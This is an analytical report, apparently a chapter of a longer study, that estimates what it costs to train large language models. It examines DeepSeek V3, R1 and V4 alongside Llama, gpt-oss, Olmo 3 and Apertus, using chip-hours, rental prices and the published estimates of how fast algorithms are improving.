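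Blackwell rents then rose so much that training on the newer chip may no longer save money. A B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the GPT-4-size run takes about 5.9 million B200-hours at the same utilisation. At Ornn's prices, the run would have cost $14 million in early March 2026 and $29 million six weeks later. At the median posted prices in Sarı's index in November, it would have cost $47 million on B200s, at $7.99 an hour, and $58 million on H100s. At the prices EconoTimes gives for 28 November, $9.52 for a B200 and $2.95 for an H100, it would have cost $56 million on B200s and $44 million on H100s.

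Part of the explanation is probably memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but EconoTimes' price for it was $6.88, more than twice as high. Companies that run large models for customers need the H200's extra memory, while a training run can often do without it. SemiAnalysis likewise found that H100s can be the best value for training even though the largest models run best on GB300s. (In Sarı's index the premium for an H200 was only 18 per cent, so its size is very uncertain.)

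Buyers still gain from the newer chips. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists 2026 asking prices of $40,555 per GPU for a new server with eight H100s and $68,035 per GPU for one with eight B300s. At those prices, enough H100 servers for a GPT-4-size run would cost $276 million, while B300 servers that do the same work would cost $185 million, a third less. Refurbished H100s, at $30,750 each, would cost $209 million. A company that has to rent, however, may find the H100 cheaper.

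## DeepSeek: the $5.6 million and $294,000 claims

At the end of 2024, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for about $2 an hour. That December DeepSeek, a Chinese developer spun off from the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, used the same price to calculate that training its new model, V3, cost $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia soon lost about $600 billion of market value in a single day. By then many people thought DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million developing R1. DeepSeek had claimed only that training V3 cost that much at the $2 rental price, and most critics of the figure were arguing about a different one.

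### DeepSeek's own sum

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, which has the same arithmetic speed but slower connections to other chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the work into three stages:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
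| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training is the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. The cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens in pre-training, and about 54 days to complete all of pre-training.

DeepSeek presented the $2 rental price as an assumption. Right after giving the total, it wrote that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries. The $5.576 million is therefore what the final training run would have cost at the assumed rental price. Nobody paid that amount, because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out.

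The total depends on the hourly price assumed. The same hours come to $10.9 million at $3.91 an hour, the price of an H100 in SemiAnalysis's composite index in late 2024. They come to $3.2 million before electricity at $1.15 an hour, the amortised cost of an H100 in 2025. The $3.2 million figure is probably closer to DeepSeek's own cost.

### Checking the chip-hours

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The parameter rule gives:

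6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, 2.664 million hours would supply 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's figures therefore imply 35 per cent utilisation, well within the usual range for large runs.

The reported hours look, if anything, slightly more than the training needed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and measured against the chips' higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation was only about 17 per cent, half of what some companies were reaching by mid-2024. The H800's slow connections between chips probably explain part of the difference. DeepSeek put a lot of engineering into working around them, with a schedule that moves data between chips while they calculate.

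*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics (2025)* compares the $5.6 million claim with a general formula for training costs. The formula predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10 per cent fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because it implies a price of $1.16 per chip-hour instead of $2.

Most of V3's low cost comes from using only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. If all 671 billion parameters had processed all the text, the run would have taken 18 times as much compute and cost about $100 million at the same price per unit of compute. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply that it had seven times as many active parameters as V3 and trained on slightly less text, so V3 needed less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

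Outsiders can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek released them, but they can't check how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million. For the cost to reach $100 million at $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek would have needed 265 trillion tokens, eight times what it reported for its largest model in 2026. The $5.6 million figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

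### R1 and the $294,000

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek taught it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to score better. For each question the model writes 16 answers. In mathematics and programming, simple rules can score them, by comparing a result with the known solution or running the code on test cases. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, according to each answer's advantage:

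advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The method needs no worked solutions written by people. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's first such model, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students.

DeepSeek gave no compute figure when it released R1. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for SemiAnalysis, called the omission "not an accident" and argued that the true number would reveal more chips than DeepSeek's public account suggested. The number came out in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists:

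| Stage | Chips and time | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 covers more than R1's final run. The 80 hours on 512 chips account for only 28 per cent of the total, and more than two thirds went on R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model, training it on a few thousand readable examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then returned to the base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.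 About 600,000 of those examples were correct answers picked from the output of the partly trained model.

A rough count of operations supports the training hours DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, a total of 5.3 million. Each token takes about ten operations per active parameter: two to generate it, six to train on it and two to compare the model with a frozen copy that keeps it from drifting too far. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, the training took 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4 per cent of what 512 H800s could do in 198 hours at peak speed. Even if every answer had run to 32,768 tokens, the limit for most of the training, the share would be 18 per cent. Low utilisation makes sense because the model generates its answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

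Another Chinese developer reported a similar cost. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a model with 46 billion active parameters, took three weeks on 512 H800s, or 258,000 chip-hours, and cost $0.53 million. So the SemiAnalysis suspicion was probably wrong, since R1 needed a quarter of the chips in V3's cluster and disclosing that would not have exposed a hidden fleet of chips.

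The larger omission from the $294,000 figure is the cost of training V3, because R1's training started from V3's base model. The two totals together come to $5.87 million. The supplement also mentions trials on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, but the cost table has no line for them. The table also leaves out the separate models that scored R1's answers for helpfulness and safety, and the people who checked some of the training examples.

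DeepSeek also used an early R1-series model to help teach V3 to reason in post-training, but V3's table leaves out that model's own training. Casper and colleagues would count it, since DeepSeek had to build the model. Even R1's full 147,000 chip-hours would add only 5 per cent to V3's total. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek saved money by using work that OpenAI had paid for, but the chip-hour count stays the same.

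### How a final run became a development cost

The $5.576 million figure for V3 had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, but people came to associate it with R1, the model that drew the attention. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported that, by the company's account, R1 had taken only $6 million and 2,048 GPUs to train. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributed Nvidia's record $600 billion fall to the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources of large technology companies.

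Investors were comparing the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run with the billions American companies were spending on all their AI work. The gap between final runs alone is still large, but much smaller. Outside estimates put the final run of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training more than two years before V3, at $63 million to $78 million in rent, or 11 to 14 times the cost of V3's.

At the end of January, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost $1.6 billion. TechSpot mistakenly presented this as the "true costs" behind the $5.576 million, as though DeepSeek had understated its bill almost 300-fold. The two numbers could both be right, because the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of several years' worth of equipment. DeepSeek shares that equipment with High-Flyer, and they also use it for trading, serving customers and other research.

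In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written that same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, put the fall in Nvidia's shares at about 17 per cent and called it "baffling". He expected developers to put any savings into larger models. Nvidia's sales since then support this view. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, including networking, was about the same as its revenue from computing hardware in the entire fiscal year to January 2025. But Patel and colleagues were premature in writing that extra demand from DeepSeek's models was already affecting H100 and H200 prices, as one-year H100 contracts kept getting cheaper until that October.

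### What the critics disputed

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's number at face value but objected to comparing it with billions of dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, without using a larger or more expensive model, and Amodei considered it still clearly better than V3 at some tasks, such as real-world programming.

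Amodei then argued that V3 was no surprise. If the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost about a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth another factor of two in cost, so a developer following the trend would have spent about an eighth of what Sonnet cost. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

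Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, so the argument works if "a few $10M's" means $45 million or less. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and somewhat behind the trend. But the conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei offered as a guess. A paper by his team in 2020 had estimated a rate of 1.68 times a year from better methods alone. At that rate, with the same allowance for V3's weaknesses, the expected gap is 3.4 times, and V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million. Amodei also didn't say whether the Sonnet figure includes experiments, and he was writing as a competitor of DeepSeek who wanted stricter export controls. His strongest point doesn't depend on these estimates. American models of similar ability had cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and the reports that compared DeepSeek's $6 million with billions were wrong.

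Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the "$6M" headline figure wrong, but they gave no other estimate of the chip-hours. They objected that the training run is a small part of what a model costs, because DeepSeek had also spent months of staff and chip time on ideas such as a new method for reducing the memory V3 needs. That is true, and DeepSeek had said so itself. They also listed the cost of owning the hardware among the omissions, which is only partly fair, since a rental price is supposed to cover it.

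According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America made a similar objection, calling the claim "misleading" because it omitted research, experiments, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had listed nearly the same exclusions under its own total, so the criticism fits much of the press coverage better than it fits DeepSeek's report.

Other critics focused on how many chips DeepSeek had. Patel and colleagues estimated about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many H20s on order. US officials and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also alleged that DeepSeek held large numbers of restricted chips. H100s had been under export controls since their release, so Amodei inferred that any DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though he noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. How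 many chips DeepSeek had, and how it got them, matters much less for V3's cost than for judging the controls, because the run needed only 2,048 H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023.

The estimates of the fleet's value are rough. The $1.6 billion is $32,000 for each of 50,000 chips, roughly the price of an H100 with its share of the server and network. But more than half the fleet seems to have been H20s, which cost less than half as much as H100s. The total may include the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at around $1 billion.

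He also guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs. His estimate of the gap in chips was far too low for at least one of them. If 30,000 of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were H20s, all 50,000 together were equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s at the end of 2024, about 16 times as many.

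### What V3 probably cost to develop

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the development cost, but other companies' spending allows a rough estimate. At the three developers that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending. If V3's $5.6 million final run was a similar share, DeepSeek's total research and development compute budget for the model was between $25 million and $58 million. The lower multiples from Cottier and colleagues give $7 million to $22 million.

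Staff are an additional cost. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek at about 150 employees and reported offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. If we assume an average of just $200,000, 150 people would cost $30 million a year, more than five times the cost of the final run. V3 therefore probably cost tens of millions of dollars in total.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero and R1, starting from V3 | $0.29 million |
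| V3's final run at $2 an hour | $5.6 million |
| V3's share of research and development compute, by other companies' ratios | $25–58 million |
| Purchase of 2,048 H100s at 2025 server prices | $63 million |
| All of DeepSeek's servers, according to SemiAnalysis | $1.6 billion |

A newcomer with $6 million could not have repeated DeepSeek's training run in 2024. Renting 2,048 H100s for a year at $2 an hour came to $36 million, with $9 million due in advance, which was more than DeepSeek's run cost. A two-month contract would have cost more per hour. The newcomer would also have needed DeepSeek's methods, which DeepSeek had developed on its own chips over several years with High-Flyer's money.

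Repeating the work became much easier once DeepSeek had published it. V3's design, training settings and parameters are free to download, so another team could skip most of the search for a design and settings that work. A team that wanted only the reasoning ability could start from V3 and spend about $82,000, the cost of R1's own training, provided it could assemble the training examples and got the settings right on the first try.

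### V4, without a price

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek was less open about the cost of training this time. The introduction and training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe the models' design in great detail but don't give the chip-hours or dollar cost, or name the chips used for training.

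The compute is still easy to estimate:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is three times V3's compute and a little under half of a GPT-4-size run. On H100-class chips at V3's 35 per cent utilisation, that much compute takes 7.8 million chip-hours, which cost $16 million at $2 an hour and $21 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed more than five months, while 10,000 chips could have finished in about a month. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cost would be $14 million to $19 million.

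The true cost was probably higher because of factors the parameter rule leaves out. The loss spiked repeatedly during V4's training, although V3's training had needed no rollbacks. DeepSeek's remedy slowed training by about 20 per cent while active, but DeepSeek used it only after a spike and considered the overall delay negligible. V4 also trained partly on texts of up to a million tokens, where the operations that relate tokens to one another account for more of the computation.

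Post-training had also grown since V3, when it took 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialised models for fields such as mathematics and programming, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled more than ten of these teachers into a single model. By the standard of Casper and colleagues, V4's cost should include all of those teachers, but no public figure exists for any of them.

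The choice of chip could change the estimate too. DeepSeek tested one part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei accelerators, and reported that this part ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as the usual approach in general use. The tests involved running a model, including generating answers for reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Is Here* reports that Huawei confirmed its chips can run V4, but that DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used to train the model.

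DeepSeek describes an 8-bit floating-point training system for V4. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support that format natively, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, but Huawei's newer 950 series does, so the format makes it only somewhat more likely that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Raw speed would not have ruled Huawei out. Tech Buzz China equates 16,000 of the 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia Blackwells in full-precision arithmetic, enough to train V4-Pro in under a month if they reached the same utilisation, which is doubtful. If DeepSeek did use Huawei chips, the rental price of an H100 would be a poor guide to the cost.

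DeepSeek assessed V4-Pro as three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. It stayed that close with a much smaller final training run than frontier models use. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released five months later, is almost 100 times V4-Pro's.

V4-Flash is the better comparison with V3. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's, yet its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3 of the same size, on most of DeepSeek's tests. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $4 million. At $2.74, the rent for an H100 in October 2026, it would cost $5.5 million, almost the same as DeepSeek's 2024 figure for V3. Higher rents had offset the saving from using less compute.

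## Developers that publish their chip-hours: Meta, OpenAI, Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus project

DeepSeek's critics could argue about V3's cost in detail because DeepSeek had published the chip-hours used to train it. Other developers have published theirs too, so anyone can estimate the cost by multiplying the hours by a rental price, without relying on an executive's claim.

Meta releases the parameters of its Llama models for anyone to download. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives about 6.4 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B and 7.0 million for the later Llama 3.3 70B. Meta trained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40 per cent utilisation, that model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 27 million H100-hours. *Buy versus Build* puts the model's pre-training at 54 days, but 16,000 chips supply only 21 million hours in that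 time, so the full run would have needed 51 per cent utilisation. The 54 days probably cover only part of the run.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's hardware secret but published the chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100-hours for that model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

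Two other disclosures come from outside the industry. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, trained Olmo 3 32B in about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.38 million chip-hours. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million. In Switzerland, the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus 70B with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run. A second version followed in October 2026, and its logged training runs took about 2 million GPU-hours (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*).

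The Swiss machine, Alps, uses Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. *Democratizing AI* (2025) gives the GH200's peak speed as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the same as the H100's, so the table uses $2 an hour for both.

| Model | Year | Developer | Chip | Chip-hours | FLOP | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | company | H100 | 6.4 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | $13 million |
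| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | company | H100 | 27 million (calculated) | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | company | H100 | 2.1 million | 1–3 × 10^24 (calculated) | $4.2 million |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | public universities | GH200 | 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | non-profit | H100 | 1.4 million | 1.1 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B and 70B) | 2026 | public universities | GH200 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10^24 (pre-training only) | $4 million |

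At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, all the costs would be 37 per cent higher.

The range for gpt-oss-120b is wide because OpenAI published the chip-hours but not the number of training tokens. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2.1 million H100-hours come to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. But the model has about 5 billion active parameters, so that would be enough compute to train it on 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used for V4. If OpenAI used as many tokens as DeepSeek, the run took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation was 13 per cent. A lot of reinforcement learning, which uses chips inefficiently, could also explain the high number of chip-hours.

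### Checking Olmo 3 and some stranger numbers

Ai2 published enough detail to test the cost formula. Its main pre-training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation this takes about 740,000 H100-hours and costs $1.5 million, a little over half of Ai2's figure. Ettinger and colleagues measured 41 per cent utilisation, so the assumed utilisation doesn't explain the gap.

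The schedule explains the gap. Ai2's main run used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days, a total of 977,000 chip-hours. At the measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, it should have taken 780,000, so crashes, restarts and other interruptions took up a fifth of the time. Utilisation over the whole run was about 30 per cent. Two shorter stages of training on selected data and long texts add 61,000 chip-hours, and nine days of post-training add 221,000. The last 117,000 are for the half of the cluster that the main run did not use in its first 9.5 days. Ai2's price covers the whole cluster for the whole period, which is what a customer renting it would have paid.

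An outsider estimating chip-hours from the parameters, tokens and correct utilisation would thus have been wrong by almost a factor of two. Reported utilisation usually describes a run while it is going well.

Copying can also introduce errors into published figures. *Buy versus Build* lists Apertus's chips as H200s instead of GH200s. It also gives a training cost of $0.213 per token for the Chinese model Step-3, which would make the total more than $4 trillion. For Gemma-SEA-LION-9B, a model adapted for Southeast Asian languages, it lists 1,350 H100-hours and about 200 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens would take more arithmetic than an H100 could do in 1,350 hours, even at its 8-bit peak. If the 1,350 hours are clock time on a server with eight chips, the total is 10,800 chip-hours and utilisation is a plausible 28 per cent.

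### Experiments, data and larger models

Ai2's $2.75 million covers more than a final run because it includes several attempts at post-training. For one stage, Ai2 tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The total excludes Ai2's earlier work developing its methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also excludes the finished 7B model, which would take about 214,000 H100-hours ($0.4 million) at its measured speed. After the first release, Ai2 continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, at a further cost of about $0.2 million.

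Choosing the training text can cost as much as training on it. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compared ways of selecting text, estimates that its runs took 1.2 million H100-hours, or $2.4 million at the same price. That total includes 859,000 logged hours and an allowance for failed runs and other untracked work.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues say their count of 6 million GPU-hours is an underestimate because it omits failures, downtime and early performance problems. They think a realistic schedule, with a working system already in place, is 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to 8.8 million chip-hours, or $18 million. The main run also doesn't include the smaller 8B model or tests on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The chip-hours don't include salaries for the roughly 100 people on the author list.

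The second Apertus project is one of the few whose total compute allocation is known. Its logged training runs used about 2 million of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to it, or 22 per cent. This is close to the top of the range that Denain and Wu found for companies. The team may not have used the whole allocation, so the true share could be higher.

Published chip-hours can also leave out the cost of using a larger model. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers generated an artificial set of training texts called SYNTH and trained small models on it. The project used 16,044 H100-hours, of which 6,145 produced the final texts and the rest went on development. At $2 an hour, the total is about $32,000. But the researchers also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce training examples for their helper models, and the chip-hours exclude those calls, so the total leaves out Google's bill.

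Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron depends on a larger model much more directly. *Buy versus Build* lists 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000, for its reinforcement learning, but Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B. Building such a model without Meta's parameters would cost about $50 million more. OpenAI likewise reused filters from GPT-4o to remove dangerous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss. If it also trained gpt-oss on its larger models' answers, Casper and colleagues would count a share of those models' training too.

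### Kimi K2, a price without chip-hours

A dollar figure adds little when the developer has not published its chip-hours, as with Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot disclosed that the model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Buy versus Build* leaves the entries for Kimi K2's chips, hours and cost blank.

The parameter rule gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's K2. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, that takes 2.1 million chip-hours and costs $4.2 million. The cost falls from $5.6 million at 30 per cent utilisation to $3.3 million at 50 per cent. A press report of a few million dollars would therefore be plausible, but it would not be evidence of what Moonshot paid, because a journalist could have calculated the number the same way. OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss-120b happens to be 2.1 million chip-hours too,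 but it is much more reliable than the K2 estimate because OpenAI knows how long its chips ran.

### Who still discloses

Large companies are disclosing such facts less often. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from revised questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and stopped in 2025. Of the 13, only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final run of their main model. DeepSeek also published less about V4's training than about V3's.

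Releasing a model for download doesn't guarantee disclosure either. *Buy versus Build* has chip-hours for only eight of its 25 models, and for two of those the hours cover reinforcement learning alone. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no sign of the training chip for more than 40 per cent. They counted indirect clues, such as a mention of Nvidia's software, so the share of developers who plainly state their chips must be well below 60 per cent, and fewer still give the hours.

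Small and public developers have continued to publish their chip-hours in 2026. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a "sovereign" model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on A100s, and cost €500,000 at €2 an hour. The same 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP would take 40,000 hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and cost $80,000 at $2 an hour. Most of the difference comes from the older chips and the 21 per cent utilisation in pre-training. For *Puro-2B* (2026), a small laboratory trained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s, which Nvidia sells for gaming. It used 22,500 GPU-hours and spent less than $5,090, or less than 23 cents an hour.

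These developers have less to lose by disclosing their chip-hours. Their reputation depends on others being able to repeat their work, while competitors could learn something about a leading company's plans from its compute figures. As a result, the public record is better for the cheapest models than for the ones that matter most to the debate about rising costs.

### What public institutions can train

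Apertus 70B took about as many chip-hours to train as Meta's Llama 3 70B, a little over 6 million. The two models have the same number of parameters, and each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If Meta's count includes downtime, the comparable figure for Apertus is 8.8 million hours, which is only 38 per cent more than Meta's.

Reaching that speed took a good deal of engineering. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how CSCS adapted a machine that climate researchers and other scientists also use. Slow storage made training speed erratic until the team moved the data to faster drives. Faults in a GPU driver and the Linux operating system also slowed or crashed the machine. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Nvidia and the machine's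 manufacturer, HPE, provided help that a university renting the same number of chips would not automatically get.

CSCS granted the Apertus team time on Alps, which has 10,752 GH200s. At the 2025 price of H100 servers, buying 4,096 chips would cost about $127 million, ten times what the run would cost at rental prices, and buying Ai2's 1,024 H100s would cost $32 million. Both projects were affordable because someone had already assembled a cluster and could set aside a large part of it for months.

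Apertus scored lower than Olmo 3.1 Think on Ai2's tests, although its pre-training took about six times as much compute. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Apertus scored 70.2 per cent and Olmo 86.4. Qwen 3 32B, a similar-sized model that Alibaba trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo, scored 88.8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus because its developers did not train it to reason at length before answering. They also had other aims, such as using text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not English, and excluding websites whose owners had opted out.

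None of the public or non-profit models in the table took as much compute to train as GPT-4. Apertus 70B took about a third as much and Olmo 3 about a twentieth. Alps could complete a GPT-4-size run in about 72 days at the utilisation Apertus achieved, but only by using every GH200 in the machine and stopping all other research on those chips. On 4,096 chips, the run would take more than six months. For a state with such a machine, demand from other scientists is a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

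Singapore has taken a cheaper route through its government-funded SEA-LION project, which adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages by training it on 200 billion more tokens. *Buy versus Build* lists 63,360 H100-hours and 12,800 H200-hours for the project. At $2 an hour for either chip, those hours would cost about $150,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the cost of Llama 3 70B. But the project relied on Meta having already paid to train the Llama model and released it for free.

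## How fast the cost of a given ability falls: estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

A country that can't set aside its whole supercomputer for a GPT-4-size run can instead wait until the same ability takes less compute. How long it has to wait depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, a developer would need 27 times less compute at the low end and 216,000 times less at the high end.

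### Predicting old text

The usual low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. It treats two models as equally able if they predict this text equally well. It then fits the loss formula behind MosaicML's GPT-3 offer, modified so that the value of each parameter and each training token grows at a steady rate. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, so it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year.

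*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result more exactly, as a halving time of 8.4 months with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to a fall of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, close to the 2 to 6 times in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The real uncertainty is larger. The method assumes that all developers have equally good methods and data at any one time, which Epoch AI, which did most of the work, now calls clearly false. Updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The test is also narrow, since people no longer judge a model by how well it predicts Wikipedia articles. The estimate also leaves out all progress in post-training.

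### Many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, are closer to what users care about, but the best models soon get nearly everything right, so few tests last long enough to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

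score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit puts even models with no tests in common on the same scale. The estimated capability is 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

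The next step separates compute from methods:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one recipe at several sizes. The average estimate of k was 0.168. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

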